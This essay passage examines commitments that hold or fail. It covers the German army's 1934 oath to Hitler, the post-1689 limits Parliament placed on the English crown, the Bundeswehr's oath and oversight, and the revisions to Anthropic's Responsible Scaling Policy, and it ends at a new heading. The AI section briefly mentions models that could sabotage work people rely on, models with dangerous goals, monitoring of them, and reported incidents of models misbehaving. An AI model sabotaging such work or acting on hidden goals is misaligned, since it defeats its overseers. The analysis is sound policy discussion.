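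Beck, now chief of the general staff, was no readier to act. When his deputy Franz Halder pressed him, Beck replied that Halder was asking for mutiny and revolution, and that those words did not exist in a German officer's dictionary. Fritsch briefly considered armed resistance but did not want to start a civil war over his own case. Even after Hitler refused to take his word, Fritsch wrote that he was grateful from the bottom of his heart for the trust Hitler had always shown him, "except in this case".

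These men hardly mentioned the oath when they gave their reasons. Krausnick does count it among the deeper causes of their failure, along with the army's acceptance of the 1934 murders and the changes brought by conscription. But most of the practical obstacles came from a lack of information. Hitler had kept the generals from learning what had happened, and each had to guess how the others would react. This put them back in the position of the captains under Myerson's absolute ruler, this time because Hitler had ordered them to keep quiet.

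Brauchitsch became commander-in-chief already personally indebted to Hitler, who provided substantial financial help so that he could divorce and remarry, apparently in the form of a lifelong pension for his first wife. Brauchitsch also agreed to bring the army closer to Nazi ideas and to retire or move several generals. Krausnick leaves open whether the money affected particular decisions, but he thinks it reduced Brauchitsch's inner independence, which seems a safe conclusion.

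In June Hitler assembled the generals again, at an airfield near Stralsund, to hear the court's reasons for acquitting Fritsch. He expressed deep regret and blamed the blackmailer and minor officials, but refused to reinstate Fritsch. Several generals were considering resigning. Brauchitsch told them that war with Czechoslovakia was now certain and asked them to stay, and they did. People close to Brauchitsch also feared that if the generals resigned together, Hitler would fill their posts with SA and SS leaders. They would have had less reason to fear this if the army had had no armed rival.

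On 11 August Fritsch accepted the honorary command of an artillery regiment, praised Hitler in his speech, and closed with a *Sieg Heil*. Six days later Hitler issued his decree on the armed SS.

### Beck's attempt at a strike

By the summer of 1938 Beck had changed his mind about what an officer was permitted to do. He believed that an attack on Czechoslovakia would bring in Britain and France and that Germany would lose. He argued in memoranda that a soldier's obedience ended where his knowledge, conscience and responsibility forbade him to carry out an order. He wanted Brauchitsch to lead the commanding generals in refusing together and, if necessary, resigning.

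The senior generals met on 4 August. Most of them shared Beck's fear of a European war, but Brauchitsch did not ask them to act on it. Beck resigned on 18 August. Hitler asked him to keep his resignation secret during the crisis, and he agreed, so his protest could not serve as a signal to anyone else. Graml says that Beck was left alone, and that Erich von Manstein, in Graml's view the ablest general in the Wehrmacht, wrote to reproach him for resigning.

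The oath is a poor explanation for this failure. An officer who resigns no longer has orders to disobey, so even a devout believer in the oath could have resigned with a reasonably clear conscience. Beck needed only a dozen or so generals to do so at the same time. They may have felt that resigning together on the eve of a war came close to mutiny, but it was still much milder than a coup.

Some officers in military intelligence were planning a coup in the same weeks. Graml writes that they had no regiment of their own. They were counting on troops under Witzleben, who commanded the Berlin district, and on Hitler ordering an attack. At the end of September Britain and France agreed at Munich to let Hitler take the Czech borderlands, which removed the occasion for the coup.

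### How an oath can weaken a threat

The generals could restrain Hitler only if he thought it likely that enough of them would act together. The oath could make joint action less likely in two ways. An officer who rebelled would be breaking a promise made before God as well as risking his life, and each officer had more reason to doubt that his colleagues would join him.

Officers' doubts about one another may have mattered more than the private burden of breaking the oath. If stopping Hitler takes at least six of ten commanders, one who is ready to act needs five of the other nine. If each of those nine has a 70% chance of joining, and they decide independently, he will get at least five about 90% of the time. If each one's chance of joining falls to 50%, so does his chance of getting five, and at 30% it is only about 10%. A moderate increase in everyone's reluctance can therefore make the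 plan likely to fail. Officers who see the odds getting worse also become less willing to join, which lowers the odds further.

An officer in this position may think the oath worthless and still do nothing, because he expects the man in the next headquarters to take it seriously. Even if that man invokes the oath only because he is afraid, his colleagues have to assume he will not help them.

Fritsch made this worse in January 1935 when he instructed officers that the oath forbade criticizing Hitler. Officers who wanted to act together first had to find out who agreed with them, and that meant voicing such criticism aloud. A general who mentioned his doubts to a colleague now risked the colleague feeling bound to object or to report him.

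In April 1938 Hitler told his army adjutant that most of the generals had rejected him and still did. By then he had removed two of the most senior and lost nothing by it. Even when he did not know what the generals thought, he could see what they did, and he could tolerate a great deal of private dislike if it never led them to act together.

### Conscience, excuse or symptom

Historians and former officers have argued ever since about how much difference the oath really made.

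Some officers plainly did feel bound by the oath. According to von Groote (1964), the problem of the oath played an essential part in the preparations for the attempt on Hitler's life in July 1944. The conspirators, led in Berlin by Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg, decided to kill Hitler rather than arrest him partly because his death would release the soldiers from their oath. This would hardly have mattered to them unless they thought some soldiers felt bound by it.

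The events of 20 July seem at first to bear them out. Stauffenberg's bomb went off but Hitler survived, and as the news spread, support for the coup collapsed. The plotters had ordered Major Otto Ernst Remer's battalion to seal off the government quarter in Berlin, but Remer turned against them after speaking to Hitler by telephone. Field Marshal Günther von Kluge, the commander in the west, had long known of the conspiracy but refused to act once he learned that Hitler was alive.

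This evidence is hard to interpret because Hitler's survival both kept the oath in force and made the coup much more likely to fail. An officer who cared only about ending up on the winning side would have behaved just as Kluge did.

Conscience also led some officers to break the oath. Helmuth Stieff had pinned his hopes on it in 1934, but Graml names him among the few officers whom the atrocities in Poland turned into opponents of the regime in principle. He joined the plot, and the regime hanged him in August 1944. Beck, Witzleben and Olbricht also died for their part in it. All of them had sworn the oath, which delayed some of them but did not stop them.

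Refusing the oath was far more dangerous for a conscript than resigning was for a general. Jehovah's Witnesses, who swear no oaths to any earthly power, rejected both the oath and military service, and according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, military courts tried and executed at least 250 of them. When General Beck resigned, he went into retirement. Other senior officers could have done the same, so it is hard to accept that they had no way out.

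The museum says that potential resisters described their dilemma as one of honour, "honestly for some, conveniently for others". Their earlier conduct gives good reason to suspect convenience. Until December 1933 the same officers were under oath to the Weimar constitution, and that year they stood by while Hitler destroyed democratic government. Some may have told themselves that he was changing the constitution lawfully. Still, the oath to the constitution troubled them much less than they later claimed the oath to Hitler did.

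Money was another motive. The historian Norman Goda has documented Hitler's system of secret, tax-free payments to his most senior officers during the war. The payments depended on Hitler's continued favour. Field marshals received 4,000 Reichsmarks a month on top of their pay, and colonel generals 2,000. Some also received much larger gifts. Kluge got 250,000 Reichsmarks for his sixtieth birthday in 1942, and the tank general Heinz Guderian got a landed estate.

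The payments do not prove that these men obeyed for money, since most would probably have obeyed anyway. Kluge kept in touch with the conspirators even after receiving his gift. But Hitler evidently did not think the oath was enough on its own, and an officer who was taking secret money from him had a strong reason to explain his obedience afterwards as a matter of honour.

Graml thinks the decisive change lay elsewhere. In his account, the army helped Hitler destroy every other source of power in Germany, and each time it became weaker relative to him. Hitler, unlike the army, had a mass following. Rearmament, which the officers had wanted more than anything, then completed this shift in power. The army grew tenfold between 1933 and 1939. The old Reichswehr had been a closed body of hand-picked volunteers who followed their commanders, but the new army was a cross-section of German society,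 and Hitler dominated it as he dominated the country.

Bock's fear that his own soldiers would shoot him may have been exaggerated in the summer of 1934, but Graml thinks it soon came close to the truth. Hitler's successes also made his generals look foolish. In 1936 Blomberg was so nervous about reoccupying the Rhineland that he wanted to pull back the three battalions that had crossed the river. France did not respond, and Hitler remarked soon after that if he had listened to his generals he would not be standing where he was.

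On this view the oath was mainly a symptom, because the generals swore it to a man they had already decided not to oppose. The dates support Graml, since the army accepted the murder of two generals a month before it swore the oath. The army was also easily intimidated later. In autumn 1939 the commanders of the army groups united against Hitler's plan to attack in the west, which they expected to fail, and sent threatening memoranda to the army high command. Halder, who had succeeded Beck, began preparing a coup. Hitler ended both efforts by shouting at Brauchitsch on 5 November and lecturing the assembled commanders on 23 November.

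But Bock's fear of his own soldiers cannot explain everything. In the winter after the conquest of Poland, SS and police units were murdering Jews and Polish teachers and priests. General Wilhelm Ulex reported that his troops' attitude towards these units varied between disgust and hatred. Graml himself says that the army's leaders could have used this pressure from below. Brauchitsch protested once, and Hitler answered with a contemptuous remark about "Salvation Army methods". After that, Brauchitsch ignored the killings. Once it became clear that Hitler himself was behind them, the officers' anger had no effect.

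Graml puts this down to their attachment to Hitler, which was very strong by then. The oath may have contributed to that attachment, but so did the victories and the aims that many officers shared with him. Reichenau and Brauchitsch did not have to be held to an oath to endorse the killing of Jews in the Soviet Union. In October 1941 Reichenau, who had dictated the oath, ordered his troops to show full understanding for the killing. Brauchitsch passed the text on to the other commanders in the east and asked them to issue similar orders.

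Other Germans took milder oaths or none, and they did not resist more. Civil officials, whose oath also mentioned the laws, kept working for Hitler. Graml concludes that every class, institution and profession in Germany failed. The comparison is imperfect, since a postmaster could not have overthrown Hitler, but it suggests that the oath was a small part of why soldiers did not resist.

The oath probably discouraged some officers who were already unhappy with Hitler and were wondering whether to act against him. It probably changed very little for the majority, who supported him or wanted a quiet life. It is difficult to say how many belonged to each group, because after 1945 almost everyone had a reason to claim they had been unhappy with him.

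### Had Hitler released them?

Some resisters argued that by 1944 the oath no longer bound them. Axel von dem Bussche, a young officer, had watched the mass shooting of Jews in Ukraine and then volunteered to blow himself up beside Hitler. After the war he said that a soldier's oath before God was a bond of mutual loyalty, and that Hitler had broken it many times.

The 1934 oath left out the mutual bond that Kleyser finds in older German oaths. Anyone who wanted to show that Hitler owed the soldiers something had to rely on tradition or on his letter of 20 August 1934. He had openly broken that letter's promise about arms by August 1938, yet Krausnick mentions no general who said at the time that the decree on the armed SS released the army from its oath. No court or council could declare a breach, so each officer had to judge for himself, and most who concluded that there had been one did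 so many years later, because of crimes and defeats.

The religious argument, that no oath can oblige a person to act against God's commandments, did not depend on anything Hitler had promised. Representatives of Germany's Catholic and Protestant churches had stated it openly before 1938. It was narrower, though, because it allowed a soldier to refuse to commit murder but did not obviously allow him to kill the head of state.

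The prosecutor Fritz Bauer went further in 1952, when he prosecuted Remer in Braunschweig for calling the plotters of 1944 traitors. Bauer argued that an oath of unconditional obedience to a human being was immoral and had never been valid. If he was right, the soldiers had been free since the day they swore, and nobody needed to ask when Hitler had broken faith. The court convicted Remer. Bauer's case came too late to help anyone decide what to do under Hitler, and a general in 1938 who privately held the same view would still not have known how many others did.

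### The oath at Nuremberg

Before the first Nuremberg trial opened, the Allies had agreed in the charter of the International Military Tribunal that acting on orders would not free a defendant from responsibility, although the judges could take this into account in sentencing. Keitel still relied heavily on a soldier's duty to obey. The judges found nothing in his case to justify a lighter sentence, and he was hanged in October 1946.

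The Nuremberg judges declined to declare the general staff and high command a criminal organization, because they did not think its members formed an organization in the required sense. But they wrote harshly about the officers themselves, many of whom had "made a mockery of the soldier's oath of obedience to military orders". The judges observed that these men said they had had to obey when it suited their defence, but said they had disobeyed when the prosecution confronted them with Hitler's crimes.

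An American tribunal took the same view in 1948, when it tried Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb and other senior commanders. It accepted that officers who received obviously criminal orders were in a difficult position, but held that fear of disadvantage or punishment did not excuse obeying them.

These rulings dealt with whether an oath could excuse a crime. They did not decide whether it had obliged anyone to leave Hitler in power, the question that had troubled Beck and Stauffenberg. The first tribunal did, however, write that "Hitler could not make aggressive war by himself" when it rejected the argument that a dictator's subordinates could not have conspired with him.

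## Limits on power that held: England after 1689 and the West German army

Hitler got the army's obedience in 1934 all at once and with no time limit. When William III took the English throne in 1689, Parliament granted him the customs revenue for six months, then for another six, then for a year, so he had to keep asking for more. England is the standard example of a powerful ruler bound by others, and economic historians have argued for more than thirty years about how well the limits worked and why.

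### How the Stuart kings treated their lenders

The Stuart kings, who came to the throne in 1603, rarely had enough money. Parliament would grant taxes only in exchange for limits on royal power, so the kings sought money elsewhere, including through loans. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe how they treated their lenders. In 1617 James I raised almost £100,000 in London at 10% for one year. After a year, he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded a renewal. He then paid no interest for several years. The Crown cut the rate to 8% in 1624 and did not repay the principal until 1628. Three other loans between 1604 and 1625 also ran well past their terms. Historians call these "forced loans" because the Stuarts got most of them by threats. Leading opponents of a further loan in 1626 went to prison or faced military service abroad.

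James also sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to create only a fixed number. He then sold more than that, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. Every baronet kept his title, and *Sovereign credibility and public revenue* uses the case to show that a ruler can destroy the value of a promise without taking anything back.

A king who wants to borrow again has some reason to repay. But North and Weingast argue that reputation matters least to a ruler in a war he may not survive, and the Stuarts most needed cash during wars. Under the enforcement condition, war raised the gain from breaking a promise, and the king faced little penalty for doing so, since he could dismiss judges at will. James I dismissed Chief Justice Coke for ruling against him.

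Parliament's supporters fought Charles I in a civil war and executed him in 1649, but this did not restrain the Crown for long. The monarchy returned in 1660, and in 1672 Charles II suspended payment on more than £1 million of debt.

### What changed after 1688

James II lost his throne in 1688 after turning on his own supporters. Parliament offered it to William and his wife Mary, and over the next few years gave itself a central role in the government's finances. Only Parliament could authorize new taxes, and it gained the right to audit how the government spent them. The king also lost the power to dismiss judges at will.

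North and Weingast give two reasons why the king kept to these terms. In return, Parliament agreed to fund the government properly, which let William fight a major war against France. He also faced a credible threat of removal. Two kings had lost their thrones within forty years, and the Declaration of Rights set out the sort of conduct for which a third might be removed. Myerson's captains need this kind of shared knowledge of what counts as cheating.

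In 1694 the government sought a large new loan and invited the subscribers to incorporate as the Bank of England, which then handled the government's loan accounts. If the government stopped paying interest, the Bank would have to stop its own payments, and the government would lose access to the money it was still borrowing. The Bank could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent.

North and Weingast's main evidence is the change in government borrowing.

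| | Government debt | Interest rate on selected government loans |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.0 million | 6% to 30%, short-term loans only |
| 1693–95 | £8.4 million (1695) | 14% (1693) |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720–21 | £54.0 million (1720) | 5% (1721) |
| 1730–31 | £51.4 million (1730) | 3% (1731) |

In nine years the English government's debt rose from 2% or 3% of national income to about 40%. The long-term interest rate fell as the debt grew, although a borrower who suddenly wants far more money would normally have to pay a higher rate. North and Weingast infer that lenders had come to see the government as a much safer borrower.

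### Objections from party politics and from interest rates

Many members of Parliament would have gained from a default in the short run, because most were landowners and taxes on land helped to pay the interest on the debt. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, argues that lenders were safe only because they belonged to a larger coalition. Financiers held perhaps 10% to 15% of the seats in the House of Commons. They supported the Whig party on religious toleration, the Protestant succession and war with France, and Whig landowners supported them on the debt. The party was disciplined enough to maintain this bargain.

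The events of 1710 are good evidence for this view. Queen Anne replaced her Whig ministers with Tories, who disliked both the debt and the Bank, and in October the Tories won a landslide in the Commons. The Bank's share price fell by 20% between July and early November. The government had to pay more on its new long-term loans, and in 1711 it converted short-term navy debts into shares in the new South Sea Company without giving the holders a choice. Rates fell again under the same constitution once the Whigs controlled both houses in 1715, although peace had also returned by then.

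Stasavage thinks the institutions had some value. Between 1701 and 1708 the Whigs lacked a majority in the Commons but controlled the House of Lords, which was probably enough to block any attack on the Bank's privileges, and the government borrowed at fairly low interest rates. But a veto helps lenders only if their allies hold it. In France in 1715, one proposal to limit royal government was meant to make it easier to repudiate the debt.

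Sussman and Yafeh (2006) raise a different objection in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*. They find that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and instability, and that Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries with weaker property rights. They conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run. North and Weingast measure the fall in interest rates from 14%, which was a wartime rate from after the Revolution.

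Evidence from before 1688 also weakens the story. Sussman (2022), in *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century*, collected the interest rates that the city's government paid its lenders between 1638 and 1683. These rates fell along with Amsterdam's and matched them by 1680, at about 4%. After the Revolution, the two cities' rates moved apart again until the 1730s. So a London borrower whom lenders trusted more than the king could get cheap credit under the Stuarts.

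### What survives of the thesis

The best defence of the Revolution's importance drops much of the original argument. In *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, Cox (2012) argues that the amount people lent is a better measure of trust than the rate they charged. Charging an unreliable king more interest gives him more to gain by defaulting, so it is safer to lend him less, and for a shorter time. England had no long-term funded debt before 1693, but it had £1.2 million by 1695 and £29.6 million by 1715. Tax receipts, which had drifted down between 1665 and 1685, doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700.

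Cox traces the change to the short grants of revenue. Suppose a king has a permanent income of *P* a year and a further income of *T* that Parliament can end in *n* years, and he discounts the future at a rate *r*. Cox measures Parliament's hold over him as

*T*(1 + *r*)^(−*n*) / (*P* + *T*).

William and Mary had about £2.90 million a year, of which about £0.69 million was permanent. Cox assumes that Parliament could end the other £2.21 million within a year. At a discount rate of 10%, the threat of losing that money was worth £2.01 million, or 69% of their income. For James II the figure was 7%, because Parliament had granted him most of his revenue for life.

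Cox also doubts that the threat of removing the king did much to restrain him. Deposing a king is dangerous for everyone, and even cutting off his money could lose a war. So Parliament came to punish ministers instead. It established the principle that the king acts only on ministers' advice, and it could threaten to withhold money to force out a minister whose advice it disliked. This seems a more plausible restraint than a standing threat of revolution, since a ruler has less reason to fear a punishment that would ruin the people who impose it.

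The generals of 1938 had only expensive punishments available. Resigning would end their careers, and a coup risked civil war.

The Bill of Rights forbade the king to keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Cox points out that a king who wanted to crush Parliament would now have to break the law early, which would give his opponents time to organize. North and Weingast think the Stuarts would probably have won their earlier struggle with a standing army.

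The critics give strong reasons to doubt that investors quickly trusted the new constitution. For decades, lenders' safety depended on who controlled Parliament. But no monarch after 1689 managed to tax without Parliament's consent, and Parliament never had to rely on the king's gratitude, because he would soon need more money.

### A new oath for a new army

West Germany had no army until it created the Bundeswehr in 1955, ten years after the war. Its lawmakers knew about the 1934 oath to Hitler. Section 7 of the Soldiers' Act of March 1956, reprinted in Lexmea's *Soldatengesetz*, states a soldier's basic duty, and the oath in section 9 uses almost the same words.

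| | Oath of 1934 | Oath since 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| God | Soldiers swear "by God" | "So help me God", which soldiers may leave out |
| Sworn to | Adolf Hitler, by name | "The Federal Republic of Germany" |
| Duty | "Unconditional obedience" | "To serve loyally" |
| Purpose | None | To defend bravely "the right and the freedom of the German people" |
| Risk to life | Readiness to stake one's life at any time | Not mentioned |

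The word "loyally" (*treu*) restores the idea that Kleyser found missing from the 1934 text. The oath no longer mentions obedience. Soldiers still owe it, but under an ordinary statute that also sets its limits.

An earlier draft among the papers of the Bundestag, the West German parliament, had soldiers defending "fatherland and freedom". The final version names the Federal Republic but still does not name the constitution. Humanistische Union's *Ein problematischer Eid* (2005) argues that it should. This argument has some force because anyone who overthrew the constitution would presumably claim to speak for the Federal Republic. Section 8 of the act partly addresses the problem by separately requiring soldiers to stand up for the democratic order.

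The penalty for refusing the oath is also much lighter than it was under Hitler, whose military courts had people executed for refusing military service. A career soldier who refuses the oath today loses the job, under a rule reprinted by the legal publisher Haufe.

### Orders that soldiers must not obey

Section 11 of the Soldiers' Act requires soldiers to obey their superiors, but ignoring an order is not disobedience if the order violates human dignity or serves no official purpose. Soldiers must not obey an order if carrying it out would be a crime. A soldier who obeys anyway is guilty only if he recognizes the crime or if it is obvious from the circumstances he knows.

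The 1956 rule had a precedent in the military penal code in force under Hitler, which already made a subordinate punishable for carrying out an order that he knew was meant to bring about a crime. The earlier rule did little to stop the murders in Poland and the Soviet Union, because the people responsible for enforcing it worked for Hitler, who was behind the orders. The 1956 rule is clearer, but its value depends mostly on courts that the army's commander does not control.

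In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff of the Bundeswehr refused to keep working on a military software project because he feared it would support the invasion of Iraq. A military service court demoted him, but in 2005 the Federal Administrative Court acquitted him on the basis of his freedom of conscience.

### Who controls the army

In 1934 Hitler took over the office of the only person who could lawfully dismiss him, and the army swore obedience to him the same day. The West German constitution, the Basic Law, separates command of the armed forces from the power to dismiss whoever holds it. The defence minister commands the armed forces in peacetime, and the chancellor takes over if the country comes under attack. The Bundestag can remove the chancellor by electing a successor, and the minister then loses office too.

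The Bundestag also decides the army's size and funding through the budget, much as the English Parliament did. Its defence committee can open a formal inquiry, and any soldier can complain to a commissioner appointed by the Bundestag without going through superior officers. In 1994 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government generally needs the Bundestag's consent before sending armed forces into operations abroad.

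Hitler benefited in 1934 and 1938 because officers often did not know what had happened to their colleagues. The commissioner addresses this problem because a soldier's complaint to the commissioner reaches people outside the chain of command.

### The right to resist

Parliament added a right of resistance to the West German constitution in 1968, years after the Bundeswehr was founded. It did so alongside new emergency powers that many West Germans feared a government might abuse. Article 20 now gives all Germans the right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, "if no other remedy is available".

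A right like this applies only when the courts have stopped working, because working courts offer another remedy. No court can then enforce it, and each person has to judge alone whether the time has come to act, as the officers of 1938 did. Hitler also dismantled the Weimar constitution in steps, many of which looked lawful, and it is hard to say at which step the right would have begun to apply.

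The article may still help in a crisis. An officer who wanted to act against Hitler had to overcome the thought that he was a traitor, and to guess whether his colleagues had too. German officers today all know the article and can point to it, which could make each one a little more confident that the others would join.

Nobody knows whether it would be enough, because the Bundeswehr has never faced a comparable test. No chancellor has tried to rule without the Bundestag or ordered the army to help destroy the constitution. During the Cold War, West Germany also assigned its combat forces to NATO command and hosted large allied armies, so a military coup would have been very difficult whatever its soldiers had sworn.

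## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to stop building more capable systems if its safeguards fell behind. Nobody outside the company had power to enforce the promise comparable to the English Parliament's power to cut off William III's money or the Bundestag's power to remove a chancellor. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026 and had never paused under it.

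### How the policy worked

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a published safety framework that sets out which model capabilities require which safeguards. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund call it the first framework of its kind. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones.

The policy defined dangerous capabilities, such as giving significant help to someone making a biological weapon. Each capability required stronger limits on what users could get a released model to do, and stronger security against thieves copying the model. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and numbered them upwards. Staff tested new models at set intervals, and if a model was about to reach a capability before the matching safeguards were ready, the company had to wait. In version 1.0, Anthropic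 promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprints this central sentence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

The policy did change how the company acted. In May 2025 Anthropic decided it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from amateurs seeking weapons was low, so it put the ASL-3 safeguards into force. These include classifiers, separate AI programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the policy's rewrite, believes Anthropic's defences against such requests would have been weaker without the policy. Building them took work from many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared goal.

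The company also had trouble meeting its own terms. In October 2024, it reviewed the policy's first year and listed four lapses in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one field were not designed to give the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk, and it was probably right. But it dealt with most of them partly by changing the rules. For example, it extended the testing interval from three months to six, much as the US Congress had changed its schedule of budget cuts in 1987.

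Anthropic made a similar change in May 2025, the month it put ASL-3 into force. Version 2.2 dropped the requirement that the ASL-3 security standard stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and hardly at all from the few employees able to steal one. The argument is plausible, but it came from the company that would otherwise have had to meet the stricter standard.

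### The escape clause

Every version of the policy before 2026 let Anthropic set aside its own restrictions in some circumstances. Version 1.0 allowed this only in an "extreme emergency". Its example, which Williams and Freund quote in a footnote, was a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it.

Under version 2.0, of October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, on the reasoning that this would add little to the total risk. Neither an emergency nor a bad actor was required. If Anthropic did lower its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including from its own models, and work hard to persuade the US government to act.

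An ordinary competitor could meet these conditions. Leading AI companies tend to reach similar capabilities within months of one another, so Anthropic could probably have invoked the clause at about the time the promise began to put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic would also have judged for itself whether a rival's safeguards were equivalent, usually without being able to inspect them. Williams and Freund conclude that all the old commitments were conditional in principle.

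The clause still constrained Anthropic somewhat. Anthropic could not use it to be the first to cross a threshold unprepared, and using it meant announcing that AI had become dangerous. Karnofsky had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's original proposal included a similar clause, and METR expected a company that used it to state openly that its own scaling was no longer safe.

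### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic never used the escape clause, but it replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer contains a general promise to pause. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

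| Capability of the model | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Helps expert teams to make new and far more destructive weapons of these kinds | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument to a higher standard, probably with security against most state-backed thieves |
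| Could sabotage sensitive work that people rely on it to do | Report on its abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that it will not |
| Automates or dramatically speeds up research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, and publish externally reviewed reports | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, malicious employees and models with dangerous goals |

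Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It also kept procedural promises, including an anonymous channel for staff to report violations and a yearly outside check on whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. Williams and Freund call the safeguards it promised unconditionally "relatively modest".

The company dropped other parts of its policy besides the pause. It no longer lists the safeguards that later levels of capability would require. Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 has no such threshold. Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without giving a reason.

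In place of these terms, Anthropic added two kinds of public document. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the dangers of the company's released models and of any unreleased ones that pose significantly greater risks. In it, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". The company hopes that the embarrassment of missing a published goal will push staff to meet it. By 2 April it had reached two of the goals, neither of which seems to have been very hard, by launching its planned security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention.

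Anthropic also promised to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety, in which case Anthropic would have to match them.

These promises do not cover the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which at least one close competitor is careless. One such competitor is enough to rule out the second situation, which requires good evidence about all of them. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could loosen them if rivals did not follow, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and tightens them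 if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead.

### Revisions since February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, appears to be the latest. Since version 3.1, the policy has stated that Anthropic remains free to pause when no rule requires it, which was already true, and that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

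The most technical changes concern the threshold for automated research. Once a model crosses it, the promises to delay apply and an outside review can become compulsory. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and version 3.1 specified the pace of progress.

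Version 3.4 gives two alternative tests. A model passes the first if Anthropic's AI systems could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second requires that the pace of AI progress has doubled, or that Anthropic expects it to, and that automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

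Anthropic compares the pace of progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. If AI tools greatly speed up the work while something else slows it down by as much, Anthropic does not count the threshold as crossed. Anthropic says it wants to detect the point at which AI progress starts to feed on itself. That point is hard to define, as the company admits, but Anthropic rewrote its own test twice in five months while its models were getting closer to the threshold.

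### Whether a lone pause would help

Anthropic defends the change mainly as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger depends on all AI developers together. If the careful ones stop and the others continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

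Karnofsky expects that pausing alone in the current political climate would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and hire. He also thinks a company leading the race is in a better position to propose that everyone slow down than one that has dropped out. He can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, but he doubts anyone can describe them well enough in advance to make a binding rule.

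Williams and Freund counter that a pause would be a believable signal of danger because the company would give up so much by pausing, and that it might prompt governments to act. If the company instead acknowledged high risk in a Risk Report and justified a release anyway, the report would not have the same effect. Mowshowitz worries that a company can use its competitors' behaviour to excuse almost any decision to go ahead, and that other companies will now be less willing to make sacrifices for safety. He also criticizes Anthropic's leaders for describing the lack of political will as a fact about the world when they had done little over the years to create any.

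Karnofsky responds to the point about signals by describing a wide grey zone, in which a company can neither show that its model is safe nor convince others that it is dangerous. More than nine months after Anthropic put ASL-3 into force, and despite a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in the grey zone might persuade nobody. This is a good argument against expecting much from a single pause, but a weaker one for going ahead, because a company in the grey zone does not know that its model is safe either.

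Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to believe that the world is safer with Anthropic at the front of AI development. The claim may be true, but competition increases what a company gains by breaking a promise to pause, and a company under that pressure is badly placed to judge whether breaking the promise is also good for everyone else.

By September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). No rule required Anthropic to do so. That month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. But when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October to sell shares to the public, it did not offer to slow down alone. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company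 would accept outside evaluators by itself but wanted everything else to apply across the industry.

### When a finding costs too much

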